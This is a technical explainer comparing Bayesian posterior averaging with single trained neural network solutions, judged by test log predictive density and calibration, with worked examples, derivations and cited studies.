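# Averaging over a neural network's posterior or using a single trained solution: effects on test log predictive density and calibration

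## Two ways to predict from a trained network, and how log predictive density compares them

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the function fits a collection of examples, and the trained network then assigns a probability to every possible outcome for each new input. Ordinary training produces a single setting of the weights, but usually many other settings would fit the examples about as well, and their predictions on new inputs can differ. A Bayesian neural network averages the predictions of all the settings, in proportion to how plausible each setting is given the data.

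Researchers disagree about whether averaging over the posterior is worthwhile. Some favor averaging as Bayes' rule prescribes. Others find one good solution sufficient, at least after correcting its confidence. A third group thinks averaging helps, but would weight the solutions differently than Bayes' rule does. Much of the evidence compares the log probability that each kind of prediction assigns to data not used in training.

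### The plug-in predictive and the posterior predictive

Write D for the training data, a list of inputs xᵢ with outcomes yᵢ, and w for all the weights together. The network defines a likelihood p(y | x, w), the probability of outcome y at input x if the weights are w. A classifier computes one number per class, the logit zₖ(x, w), and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p(y = k | x, w) = exp zₖ(x, w) / Σⱼ exp zⱼ(x, w)

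In regression the outcome is a real number. A common choice, which *Simulation Priors for Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (2025) also makes, is to let the network compute a central value f(x, w) and to add Gaussian noise with variance σ²:

p(y | x, w) = N(y; f(x, w), σ²)

The log of this density is −(y − f(x, w))²/(2σ²) − ½ log(2πσ²), so a given squared error lowers it more when the assumed noise variance σ² is small.

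The prior p(w) is a distribution over the weights chosen before seeing the data. The usual one, according to Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, is an isotropic Gaussian, in which every weight independently has mean zero and the same variance λ². Bayes' rule combines prior and likelihood into the posterior:

p(w | D) ∝ p(w) ∏ᵢ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w)

The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is the set of weights with the highest posterior density. Under the Gaussian prior, finding it means minimising −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w) + ‖w‖²/(2λ²). The first term is the ordinary training loss and the second is weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights. Fortuin and colleagues therefore treat the solutions that stochastic gradient descent reaches as MAP estimates.

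The plug-in predictive fixes the weights at one value w*, such as the MAP estimate, and uses p(y | x, w*). The posterior predictive averages over all of them:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

The two predictions differ even when the posterior is centred on w*. Suppose a model for diagnosing a disease has two equally plausible settings, which give a patient logits of 1 and 5. Plugging in the middle logit, 3, gives a probability of 0.95, but the probabilities from the two settings are 0.73 and 0.99, which average to 0.86. *Progression to the mean* (2026) compares these two kinds of prediction for clinical models. The plug-in at the MAP estimate ignores uncertainty about the coefficients, while the posterior mean of the probability includes it. In regression, averaging widens the predictive distribution wherever plausible networks disagree, because the posterior predictive is a mixture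 of Gaussians with total variance σ² plus the variance of f(x, w) across the posterior.

Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a modern network. Many practical methods put a simple distribution around a trained solution. For example, *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) uses the MAP estimate both as the deterministic baseline and as the centre of its approximations. A deep ensemble instead averages the predicted probabilities of several networks trained from different random starts. *Position* (2026), which argues for sampling methods in Bayesian deep learning, describes deep ensembles as a strong baseline but a valid approximation to the posterior only in special cases.

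### Log predictive density and calibration

The test log predictive density of a prediction rule is its mean log probability, or log density, on N held-out outcomes:

(1/N) Σₙ log p(yₙ | xₙ)

Log predictive density is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural, and higher scores are better. A classifier that gives every true label probability 1 scores zero. Regression scores can be positive because densities can exceed 1. They also depend on the unit of measurement, so recording the outcome in centimetres instead of metres lowers every score by log 100, or 4.6 nats. Only differences in score between prediction rules on the same data are meaningful.

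Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) make the case for log predictive density in *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* With unlimited test data, the score equals a constant minus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of difference between distributions, from the true distribution of outcomes to the predicted one. The prediction rule with the higher expected score is therefore closer to the true distribution by that measure. With N test points, the score is an estimate, and they attach an approximate 95% interval of ±2s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of the individual log densities.

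Calibration is a narrower property. Among all the cases to which a calibrated classifier gives 80% confidence, it is right in 80%. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ|/n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here Bₘ is the m-th bin, n is the number of predictions, acc is the share of predictions in the bin that are correct, and conf is the mean confidence of all predictions in the bin. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026), a comparison of classifiers for brain tumour scans, uses 15 bins of equal width. A low ECE alone is weak evidence of quality, because a model that ignores its input and always predicts the overall class frequencies is perfectly calibrated but useless for diagnosis. The log score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the predicted probabilities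 are the true ones, so it rewards accuracy as well as calibration.

Output temperature scaling is the standard way to correct a miscalibrated classifier. It replaces softmax(z) with softmax(z/T), using one number T for the whole model; T above 1 softens the probabilities and T below 1 sharpens them. In the tumour study, the researchers fitted T by minimising the negative log-likelihood on validation data, which directly optimises the log score. Output temperature scaling doesn't change the ranking of the classes or the network's weights. It differs from the posterior temperature, an exponent that sharpens or flattens the posterior over the weights.

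One can apply temperature scaling to an ensemble's members before averaging their predictions, or to the average. Only scaling the members first can change which class the ensemble predicts. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) nevertheless reports comparable results for the two orders when all members share one temperature.

### What Jensen's inequality proves

Take m networks that give the true label of some test point the probabilities q₁ to qₘ, with mean q̄. The logarithm is concave, so its curve lies below each of its tangent lines. At q̄ this means

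log qᵢ ≤ log q̄ + (qᵢ − q̄)/q̄

When both sides are averaged over the networks, the last term vanishes because deviations from a mean sum to zero. The mean of log qᵢ is therefore at most log q̄, which is Jensen's inequality. So the mixture scores at least as well as its members on average at every test point, and therefore on every test set. The proof also works for densities and for a continuous distribution over weights. It does not assume that the model is correct or that the members come from a posterior.

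Mattei and Garreau (2023), in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, review and extend this argument. If the members are exchangeable (their order carries no information), as independently trained networks are, then the expected log loss never rises as the ensemble grows. Accuracy has no such guarantee, and their theory predicts that in large ensembles it rises on images where the average prediction converges to the right class and falls where it converges to a wrong one. When they classified skin lesions with an ensemble built by dropout (switching off random units of one network), the log loss fell steadily as they added members, while overall accuracy showed no clear trend.

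The inequality compares the mixture with a member picked at random. In practice, people deploy a network they have trained and tuned to do well, and the inequality does not prove that averaging beats that network. Suppose networks A, B and C give the true label probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01. Their average score is −1.61 nats. The mixture gives the label a probability of 0.60 and scores −0.51, a gain of 1.10. But A and B each score −0.11, so either alone does better than the mixture.

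Now add a second test point, on which A and B fail and C does well.

| Predictor | Probability of true label, first point | Score | Probability of true label, second point | Score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.90 | −0.11 | 0.01 | −4.61 | −2.36 |
| Network B | 0.90 | −0.11 | 0.01 | −4.61 | −2.36 |
| Network C | 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.90 | −0.11 | −2.36 |
| Mixture | 0.60 | −0.51 | 0.31 | −1.18 | −0.84 |

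Over the two points, the mixture beats every network in it by 1.5 nats per point. It is not the best predictor on either point, because an average never exceeds its largest term. It scores higher overall because each network makes a confident mistake on one of the points and the mixture makes none. If A had also given 0.9 on the second point, it would have scored −0.11 on both, and the mixture would have lost again. Whether averaging beats a well-chosen solution therefore depends on how the networks' errors are distributed across the test points. Determining that requires either evidence or further assumptions, such as those of the theorem that makes the posterior predictive optimal when the model and prior are correct.

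An equal mixture of m networks gives any outcome at least 1/m of the probability that each member gives it, so its log predictive density can be at most log m nats per test point below that of its best member, or 1.10 nats for three networks. This bound doesn't apply to networks outside the mixture, such as a MAP estimate that wasn't included in the average.

Jensen's inequality has no counterpart for calibration. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) shows that averaging perfectly calibrated classifiers can produce a miscalibrated result. For example, suppose half the patients have a condition, and two tests for it are each right 90% of the time, report 90% confidence, and make independent errors. When both come back positive, the probability of the condition is 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 99%, but the average is still 90%, which is underconfident. The same shift toward underconfidence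 helps when the members are overconfident.

### Averaging probabilities, logits or weights

The posterior predictive averages probabilities. Some ensembles instead average the logits and then apply the softmax. For m members, this gives the normalised geometric mean of their probabilities, which is the m-th root of the product for each class, rescaled so that the classes sum to one. In a two-class example from *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023), two members give a class probabilities of 0.7 and 0.97. Averaging their logits gives 0.896, while averaging their probabilities gives 0.835.

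The same paper proves that both kinds of average have a log loss no worse than the members' mean loss. The gain from averaging probabilities depends on the label, while the gain from averaging logits always equals the mean KL divergence from the combined prediction to the members. The two averages differ most in practice when one member is confidently wrong. In a two-class problem, averaging the logits of A, B and C at the first test point gives the true label 0.48, for a score of −0.73. If the third network's probability fell from 0.01 to 0.0001, the averaged logits would give only 0.17, while the averaged probabilities would stay at 0.60. In other settings logit averaging does better. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) combined networks that take different kinds of input and got the highest accuracy from averaged logits, followed by separately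 calibrated probabilities and then averaged probabilities, but this result does not show which method has the best log score.

In regression, the analogue is to average the outputs f(x, w) and keep the noise variance at σ², which gives the geometric mean of the members' Gaussians. This leaves out the extra variance that the posterior predictive gains when the members' outputs differ.

Averaging the weights is different from averaging the predictions, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. For example, the network a·tanh(bx) computes the same function with a = 2, b = 1 as with a = −2, b = −1, but averaging the two settings gives a = b = 0, a network that outputs zero everywhere. Stochastic weight averaging largely avoids this problem by averaging weights from the later stages of one training run, which lie close together. *Position* lists it among approximate Bayesian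 methods, but it produces a single network, whose prediction is a plug-in predictive.

### Estimating the posterior predictive from samples

In practice one draws S weight settings w₁, w₂ and so on from the posterior or an approximation to it, and computes

p̂(y | x) = (1/S) Σₛ p(y | x, wₛ)

This estimator averages the members' predictive densities and then takes the logarithm. Taking logs first would give the members' average log score, which is −1.61 in the example instead of −0.51. In *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) use this estimator for Bayesian neural networks, pooling the samples from several independent runs before they report the log score.

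The average p̂ is an unbiased estimate of the posterior predictive probability p. Its logarithm is not. By Jensen's inequality again, E[log p̂] is at most log p, so a finite sample understates the score on average. A second-order Taylor expansion of the logarithm around p gives the approximate size of the shortfall for independent draws:

log p − E[log p̂] ≈ Var[p(y | x, w)] / (2S p²)

This is the relative variance of the probabilities across weight settings, divided by 2S. Samplers usually produce correlated draws, in which case S is the smaller number of independent draws that would give the same information.

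If A, B and C make up the whole posterior, with a third of the mass each, the relative variance at the first test point is 0.48. With S = 10, the formula predicts a shortfall of 0.024 nats, and the exact value is 0.027. With S = 1, the formula predicts 0.24 nats, but the exact value is 1.10, the full gap between the mixture's log density and the average log density of its members. Sample size therefore matters whenever two methods differ by hundredths of a nat. *Bootstrap Your Own Variance* (2023) notes that earlier work in Bayesian deep learning used thirty samples without justifying the number.

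This error biases the comparison against averaging, because a plug-in predictive involves no sampling and has no such shortfall. But it is an error only when the score is used to estimate that of the full posterior predictive. For someone who deploys an ensemble of five networks, the test score of the five-network average is the correct score for the predictor they use.

Vehtari and Bockting (2026), in *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?*, advise against subtracting the estimated bias. The expansion is accurate only when the bias is small, it understates the bias when a few draws give far larger probabilities than the rest, and the correction adds noise. Large errors can also go undetected. Suppose one weight setting in a thousand gives the true label probability 0.5 and all the others give it one in a million. The correct score is −7.6 nats. A sample of thirty misses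 the exceptional setting 97% of the time and then returns −13.8, with no spread among the draws to indicate the error.

In *Log predictive density score estimation in the presence of outliers*, Gustafsson and Villani (2026) show that, for a Gaussian model, the bias in the estimated log score grows exponentially with the squared distance of the test point from the centre of the prediction. They then fitted a three-variable forecasting model to US economic data and used the log score to choose how strongly the prior should shrink the coefficients. Five repeats with 5,000 draws each gave five different values, from 0.30 to 0.80. A more stable estimator, built from the difference of two marginal likelihoods, gave 0.50 once and 0.55 four times. Much of the instability came from the third quarter of 1980, when the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation. Even with 20,000 draws, the estimated score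 for that quarter could differ between runs by 4 to 5 nats. Neural networks have far more parameters than this model, and studies of them typically use far fewer draws.

### What the score can hide

A few outliers can dominate the score even without sampling error. If a classifier gives the true label probability 0.9 on 99% of the test points and one in a million on the rest, its mean score is −0.24 nats, and the 1% of failures account for more than half of it. Another classifier could score higher by making those few predictions less extreme, even if it did slightly worse everywhere else. That ranking may be right where confident mistakes are harmful, but the mean alone does not show whether a higher score comes from a few points or from better predictions overall. Regression has a further problem when the outcomes are really discrete, such as ages in whole years, because a density can then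 score arbitrarily high by concentrating its mass in ever narrower spikes on the permitted values.

A better log score also doesn't guarantee better point predictions. Deshpande and colleagues fitted two Gaussian process models, a flexible form of regression, to a noisy sine wave. The first recovered the curve well, with a root mean squared error of 0.355, but they had fixed its noise level too high. The second missed the curve and had an error of 0.737, but it got a substantially higher log score because its noise level was fitted to match its errors.

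They mainly warn against the common practice of ranking posterior approximations by test score. In one experiment, they fitted a straight line with constant noise to data whose noise grew with the input. The exact posterior's 95% interval for the slope was 0.63 to 1.07. They then widened an accurate approximation to that posterior in steps. The test score rose with each step because wider predictions covered more of the data. The best-scoring version had a 95% interval of −0.29 to 1.99, which includes zero, so an analyst relying on it could not tell whether the input had any effect. In a second misspecified regression, they tuned an off-the-shelf approximation method, and the setting with the highest test score gave the worst approximation.

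An approximation can score higher than the exact posterior even when the model is correct. With a correctly specified linear model and ten observations, two of the stretched approximations did so, and their 95% intervals did not overlap the exact posterior's. The score measures how close the predictions are to the process that generated the data, and with little data the exact posterior predictive can be far from that process. A high test score for an approximate Bayesian network is therefore evidence that the network predicts well, but little evidence of how the exact posterior would have predicted.

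## The case for averaging over the posterior

Jensen's inequality compares an average only with its own members, so it leaves open whether the average beats a carefully trained and tuned network. In 1975 the statistician John Aitchison proved that, under the stronger assumption that the model and the prior are both correct, no prediction rule has a better expected log score than the posterior predictive.

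### Aitchison's theorem

Imagine a simulation that draws weights w from the prior p(w), then draws the training outcomes D and a test outcome y from the model with those weights. A forecaster sees D and the test input x, but not w, and has to state a distribution q(y | x, D). Many values of w could have produced the same D. Bayes' rule gives their relative frequency among all runs of the simulation that end in that D, so within those runs y follows the posterior predictive p(y | x, D) exactly. The expected lead of the posterior predictive over q is therefore

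E[log p(y | x, D) − log q(y | x, D)] = E[KL(p(· | x, D) ‖ q(· | x, D))]

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions coincide, which completes the proof. Any other rule, such as a plug-in, has a lower expected log predictive density than the posterior predictive, by exactly the KL divergence from the posterior predictive to that rule's distribution. In the earlier diagnostic example, with equally plausible logits of 1 and 5, plugging in the middle logit loses 0.06 nats per patient.

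George, Liang and Xu (2006), in *Improved minimax predictive densities under Kullback–Leibler loss*, state the theorem for a Gaussian vector with an unknown mean. They note that in this problem the posterior predictive is a plug-in density only if the prior puts all its mass on a single point. Otherwise, averaging widens the density, so no choice of w* can reproduce it.

In the same simulation, the posterior predictive is guaranteed to be calibrated, but a plug-in prediction is not. Among runs with the same D and x, each outcome's frequency equals its posterior predictive probability, so outcomes given a probability of 0.8 occur 80% of the time.

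The theorem covers only the exact posterior predictive. The predictive distribution from an approximate posterior is another q, and it beats a plug-in only if it is closer than the plug-in to the exact predictive in expected KL divergence.

### What a plug-in loses in linear regression

Linear regression is simple enough to work out the loss in full. Let y = x′β + ε, where the noise ε is Gaussian with a known variance σ², and let X be the matrix whose rows are the training inputs. With a flat prior on the coefficients β, the posterior is Gaussian. Its centre is the least-squares estimate β̂ and its covariance is σ²(X′X)⁻¹. At a test input x, the fitted value x′β̂ then has variance σ²h, where

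h = x′(X′X)⁻¹x

The plug-in predicts N(x′β̂, σ²). The posterior predictive is N(x′β̂, σ²(1 + h)), with the same centre and a larger variance.

The actual error y − x′β̂ combines the noise in the new outcome with the estimation error in β̂. These two are independent, so the error's variance is σ²(1 + h). A forecaster who knew the true β would have an expected score of −½ log(2πσ²) − ½. The plug-in's expected score is −½ log(2πσ²) − ½(1 + h), which is worse by h/2. The posterior predictive's is −½ log(2πσ²(1 + h)) − ½, which is worse by only ½ log(1 + h).

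| h | Excess loss of plug-in (nats) | Excess loss of posterior predictive (nats) | Saving from averaging (nats) | Share of outcomes inside the plug-in's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.048 | 0.0023 | 93.8% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 83.4% |
| 10 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 44.5% |

h measures how poorly the data determine the prediction at x. When estimating a mean from n observations, h is 1/n. With d coefficients, h averages d/n over the training inputs, and it grows for inputs that lie far from the bulk of the training inputs or in directions where the training inputs vary little. For small h, averaging saves about h²/4, so doubling the data cuts the saving to a quarter, which is why the two kinds of prediction converge in large samples. For large h, the plug-in's loss grows in proportion to h, while the posterior predictive's grows only logarithmically. Averaging saves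 as much on one test point with h = 10 as on some 1,600 points with h = 0.1, so a test set's mean saving may come almost entirely from a few inputs.

This derivation shows that the posterior predictive beats the plug-in at every true β, whereas Aitchison's theorem guarantees this only on average over β. The statistician Kuboki notes that the same happens in many other models with vague priors, because plugging in an estimate treats the parameter as known, which can seriously understate the spread of future outcomes.

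### Moderated outputs in classification

Averaging has a simple approximate form for two-class classifiers, even though they have no noise variance to widen. In *The evidence framework applied to classification networks*, MacKay (1992) argued that a classifier's output should be averaged over the posterior, and proposed an approximation that "moderates" the output of the most probable network. He reported that this approximation improved performance.

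Suppose the posterior for the logit at some input is Gaussian with mean m and variance v. The averaged probability is the integral of sigmoid(a) against N(a; m, v), where sigmoid(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ). This has no closed form, but the sigmoid closely resembles the cumulative normal distribution Φ(λa). Matching the two slopes at zero requires ¼ = λ/√(2π), so λ² = π/8. With Φ in place of the sigmoid the integral is easy. Φ(λa) is the probability that a standard normal variable Z falls below λa, and Z − λa is Gaussian with mean −λm and variance 1 + λ²v, so the answer is Φ(λm/√(1 + λ²v)). Turning Φ back into a sigmoid gives the moderated output:

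p(y = 1 | x, D) ≈ sigmoid(m / √(1 + πv/8))

With m = 4 and v = 16, the plug-in probability is 0.982 and the moderated one is 0.815. The exact integral is about 0.82, so the approximation is good enough here.

Moderation lowers the log predictive density by log(0.982/0.815) = 0.19 nats when the predicted class is correct and raises it by log(0.185/0.018) = 2.33 nats when the predicted class is wrong. It therefore improves the average if more than about 7.4% of such predictions are wrong. If the posterior is accurate, 18.5% are wrong and moderation gains 0.28 nats per prediction. If the plug-in probability is accurate instead, only 1.8% are wrong and moderation loses 0.14 nats per prediction.

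Moderation never moves a probability across 0.5, so in this approximation averaging changes only the confidence and not the accuracy. Output temperature scaling also changes only the confidence, but moderation's divisor, √(1 + πv/8), varies with the input. Two inputs with the same logit of 4 but posterior variances of 0.5 and 16 get probabilities of 0.975 and 0.815, whereas a single fitted temperature would give both the same probability.

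For a neural network, the Laplace approximation can be used to estimate v, the posterior variance of the logit. Near the MAP estimate, the logit is treated as linear in the weights, with gradient g. If A is the curvature matrix of the negative log posterior at the MAP estimate, then v = g′A⁻¹g. This has the same form as σ²h, the variance of a fitted value in linear regression. An input has a large v if its logit is sensitive to combinations of weights that the training data barely constrain.

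### Why neural networks should have much to gain

Modern networks often have more weights than training examples. In a linear model with that many coefficients, X′X has no inverse and a flat prior gives no usable prediction. A Gaussian prior with variance λ² per coefficient repairs this, and h becomes

h = x′(X′X + (σ²/λ²)I)⁻¹x

If x is orthogonal to every training input, the data contain no information about the prediction at x, and h is λ²‖x‖²/σ², which can be very large. The same thing can happen with a neural network, even though it is not linear, because many functions fit the training data about equally well and disagree elsewhere.

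Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, treat ordinary training as Bayesian inference with a very crude posterior, a spike at the MAP estimate. They expect almost no difference between using this estimate and averaging over the true posterior if that posterior is also sharply peaked and the predictions hardly vary where it has mass. But they argue that the data usually leave a network underspecified, so that its likelihood is diffuse and different weight settings correspond to different, equally well-performing explanations of the data. Choosing one setting discards the uncertainty at every test point where these explanations disagree, and Wilson and Izmailov consider this the fundamental reason networks are overconfident.

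Wilson and Izmailov's argument depends on averaging functions that make different predictions, which a wide spread of weights does not guarantee. They describe weight settings as redundant in the average if they give the same or similar functions, as the sign-flipped pair in the earlier tanh example does. They point to evidence that the broad regions of low training loss in real networks contain functions that differ on test data. These regions take up so much volume that they hold most of the posterior mass, even when a narrow peak has a higher density. The average therefore gives them more weight than the peak, which is where a MAP estimate lands.

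Radford Neal, whose 1996 work Wilson and Izmailov cite, made a related argument earlier. He favoured making Bayesian networks as flexible as possible, and studied the limit of infinitely many hidden units, in which the network becomes a Gaussian process. Wilson and Izmailov illustrate the idea by comparing three models of monthly airline passenger numbers: a straight line, a cubic and a polynomial with some ten thousand coefficients. The large polynomial contains the other two and is the likeliest to include a good description of the data, but most audiences avoid it for fear of overfitting. Beliefs about how the data arose should not depend on how much of it was collected. When a Bayesian averages over the posterior, the prior controls complexity, and the model need not be shrunk to suit the data set.

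Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, tested how much uncertainty remains after training by making the posterior exactly computable. They restricted the prior on the inner layer of a two-layer network to 200,000 randomly drawn settings. For each setting, the last layer is a linear regression, so the posterior predictive is an exact mixture of 200,000 Gaussians. With ten input dimensions, up to 98% of the settings kept a non-negligible weight after training for some network and data sizes. With more input dimensions and about as many training points as hidden units, often only one setting did, and the predictive distribution then had a single mode. However, the finite sample of settings may have missed other good ones.

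Fisher and Marzouk then constructed a thousand inner layers that all fit the training data equally well but gave clearly different predictions at test inputs. The spread did not shrink when the network, the input dimension and the data set grew in proportion. This supports the claim that a single solution understates the uncertainty. It is also a problem for averaging, because the prior determines any spread that data do not reduce. They warn that the full Bayesian prediction may be poorly calibrated.

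The regression formulas indicate how wrong the prior can be before averaging stops paying. Suppose the posterior predictive uses variance σ²(1 + h), but the actual mean squared error is σ²(1 + g). Averaging beats the plug-in as long as

1 + g > (1 + h) log(1 + h) / h

For h = 10 the right-hand side is 2.64. The posterior predictive can therefore overstate the variance about fourfold, giving 11σ² when the true value is 2.64σ², and still match the plug-in's score, because the log score penalises overconfidence heavily. But if the prior implies h = 10 and the true g is 0.1, the posterior predictive scores 0.70 nats per point worse than the plug-in. Underspecification makes a large gain possible, but whether a network achieves it depends on a prior that the data cannot correct.

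### Predicting several labels together

So far each test label has had its own score. A forecaster may instead have to give a probability to several labels at once, and then averaging has a further advantage. The joint predictive density of labels y₁ to yₖ at inputs x₁ to xₖ is

p(y₁, …, yₖ | x₁, …, xₖ, D) = ∫ ∏ⱼ p(yⱼ | xⱼ, w) p(w | D) dw

The product is inside the integral, so the labels are dependent. Each label carries information about w and hence about the other labels. A plug-in has only one w, so its joint prediction is the product of its separate predictions, under which the labels are independent.

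Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural Testbed*, illustrate this with two coins. One is known to be fair, and the other always lands the same way, but nobody knows which. The right prediction for a single toss is 50:50 for both coins, so scoring single tosses cannot distinguish them. For ten heads in a row from the second coin, the posterior predictive gives a probability of 1/2, while a forecaster who treats the tosses as independent gives 1/1024, a difference of 6.2 nats in log probability.

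The same effect occurs in linear regression with less extreme uncertainty. For k outcomes at the same input x, the excess loss is kh/2 for the plug-in and ½ log(1 + kh) for the joint posterior predictive. Averaging therefore saves as much as it would on a single outcome with h multiplied by k. At h = 0.1, it saves a total of 0.023 nats over ten separate predictions and 0.15 nats on one joint prediction of the same ten outcomes.

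Averaging each label's probability separately and multiplying the results does not give the joint density. *Evaluating model ensembles*, a short note on scoring rules, gives an example with two test inputs where the members' predictions at one are negatively correlated with their predictions at the other. The mixture at each input looks good, but the ensemble gives low probability to pairs of labels that break the correlation. An ensemble can therefore predict each label well on its own but still predict the labels badly as a set.

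In the Neural Testbed, Osband and colleagues compared methods under conditions close to those of Aitchison's theorem. They used randomly drawn networks to generate two-class problems with two-dimensional inputs, and trained each method on between 1 and 1,000 examples. They then measured the KL loss, which is how far a method's log score falls short of the score achieved by predicting the true label probabilities. One method used Langevin dynamics, a gradient-based sampler that would recover the exact posterior given unlimited computation. Another was an ensemble in which each member had its own random function, fixed before training, to imitate a prior.

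| Method | KL loss, one label (nats) | KL loss, ten labels jointly (nats) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tuned network | 0.129 | 1.367 | 0.078 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 | 0.079 |
| Ensemble with random prior functions | 0.129 | 1.015 | 0.085 |
| Langevin sampling | 0.122 | 0.947 | 0.082 |

On single labels, no method significantly beat the tuned network, even though the data came from the prior. Langevin sampling had the lowest loss, 0.007 nats below the tuned network's, but its ECE was slightly higher. Two-dimensional inputs partly explain the lack of a significant gain. Osband and colleagues consider even 100 training points plentiful for such inputs, so h is small for much of the benchmark. On ten labels jointly, sampling lowered the loss by 0.42 nats. The ordinary deep ensemble barely improved on either measure.

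The joint advantage shrinks when the test inputs are largely unrelated. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (2022), by Osband, Wen and colleagues, illustrates this with a bag of coins whose biases are unknown. If the test set is a few random draws from a very large bag, hardly any coin comes up twice, and a forecaster who treats all tosses as independent does almost as well as the exact Bayesian. The same happens with high-dimensional inputs. In logistic regression with five or more input dimensions, even 10,000 independently drawn test inputs did not produce a twofold difference in loss between the optimal predictor and one that always answers 50:50. The researchers restored the difference by drawing two inputs at random and repeating them to make a batch of ten. With this method on real data sets, they again found similar scores on single labels and large differences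 on joint ones.

Joint prediction matters most to someone who will act repeatedly and learn from the results, because they need to know which uncertainties one observation would resolve. In the 2021 experiments, performance on a sequential choice task correlated strongly with the joint KL loss but not significantly with the single-label loss. *Epistemic Neural Networks (2021)* proves that predictions with the best possible single-label log loss can lead to decisions no better than random ones. Most comparisons of Bayesian and ordinary networks report only single-label scores, so they do not measure this benefit.

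### Optimal only on average over the prior

Aitchison's theorem averages over weights drawn from the prior. A real problem has one true process, for which the exact posterior predictive can do worse than other predictive distributions. In a simple example, μ has prior N(0, 1), and we observe a single X from N(μ, 1) and predict a new outcome from N(μ, 1). The posterior is N(X/2, ½) and the posterior predictive is N(X/2, 1.5). The table compares the expected excess loss, in nats, of this posterior predictive with that of a cold posterior at T = ½, which halves the posterior variance, and two plug-ins.

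| Prediction rule | True μ = 0 | True μ = 3 | Average over the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior predictive, N(X/2, 1.5) | 0.119 | 0.869 | 0.203 |
| Cold posterior, N(X/2, 1.25) | 0.112 | 1.012 | 0.212 |
| Plug-in at the MAP estimate, N(X/2, 1) | 0.125 | 1.250 | 0.250 |
| Plug-in at the maximum-likelihood estimate, N(X, 1) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The exact posterior predictive necessarily performs best on average. At μ = 0 the cold posterior beats it, because the true mean is at the centre of the prior and the errors are smaller than the exact posterior implies. At μ = 3 the maximum-likelihood plug-in beats the exact predictive by 0.37 nats, because the prior pulls the prediction too far toward zero. Only about 3% of means drawn from this prior are far enough from zero for the plug-in to win, but this figure is relevant only if the prior reflects real beliefs about the mean rather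 than convenience.

However, no rule can beat a Bayesian with a proper prior at every possible truth. A rule that did at least as well at every truth would also do at least as well on average over the prior, and by Aitchison's theorem it would then have to be the Bayesian's own rule. *Minimaxity and Admissibility of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Coulson and Wells, 2026) uses this argument to show that a certain predictive density is admissible, meaning that no other rule is at least as good at every truth and better at some.

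In the blog post *How good is the Bayes posterior for prediction really?*, Yuling Yao reported a loss of this kind in an ordinary regression. He simulated data sets with 100 observations and 20 inputs from a correctly specified model, put an N(0, 2) prior on the coefficients, and sampled the posterior with Stan until every diagnostic was satisfactory. He also fitted a variational approximation, which differed markedly from the exact posterior and was too narrow. The approximation had the higher test log predictive density on average over many repetitions, though Yao did not state by how much.

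If every repetition had drawn new coefficients from the N(0, 2) prior, the theorem would rule this result out, apart from simulation error. The likelihood may have been correct, but the coefficients must have come from somewhere else. A reader of the post raised a similar objection to a logistic regression with a flat prior in one of Yao's papers, asking in what sense the model was correct when nobody can draw coefficients from a flat prior. Yao's explanation is that the narrow approximation acts like a stronger prior, and he recommends choosing a more informative prior over tuning the width of the posterior. He also cites a principle from his work with the statistician Andrew Gelman, that Bayesian procedures are optimal only when averaged over the prior. In a postscript, Gelman agrees that the full posterior is the right answer if the model is correct, but adds that the model never is. A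 misspecified likelihood is a separate problem, and it can make the posterior predictive distribution predict worse than an alternative even with unlimited data.

Narrowing the posterior does not help in general. Hansen (1999), in *Bayesian Averaging is Well-Temperated*, examined a family of rules that runs from maximum likelihood through Bayes with a flat prior to still wider averages. In the terms used here, the family is indexed by the posterior temperature T. For a Gaussian mean estimated from N observations, h is 1/N and the expected excess loss is

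½ log(1 + Th) + ½(1 + h)/(1 + Th) − ½

Setting T = 0 recovers the plug-in's h/2. The minimum is at T = 1 for every N and every true mean, so Bayes' rule gives the posterior exactly the right width. Hansen found the same for smooth models in the limit of large samples. The minimum is also fairly flat, so a moderately wrong width loses little of the benefit. At h = 1, averaging gains 0.15 nats over the plug-in with T = 1 and 0.13 with T = ½.

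Hansen's result makes it harder to explain Yao's result by narrowness alone. With Gaussian noise of known variance and a flat prior, a colder posterior predicts worse than the standard posterior whatever the true mean is. In the table above, it predicts better at μ = 0 only because the prior is informative and centred on the true mean. Yao's approximation may have benefited from something similar, or from features that Hansen's Gaussian example leaves out. Hansen warned that in the general case a wrong prior can do unlimited damage.

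A flat prior is also not a safe default in higher dimensions. George and colleagues review a result showing that, for a Gaussian mean in three or more dimensions, the flat-prior posterior predictive beats the maximum-likelihood plug-in whatever the true mean is, but loses to a posterior predictive with a different prior. The better prior favours means near zero but has heavy tails, so it shrinks weak signals and leaves strong ones nearly unchanged. Both predictives average over a posterior, so the gain comes entirely from the choice of prior.

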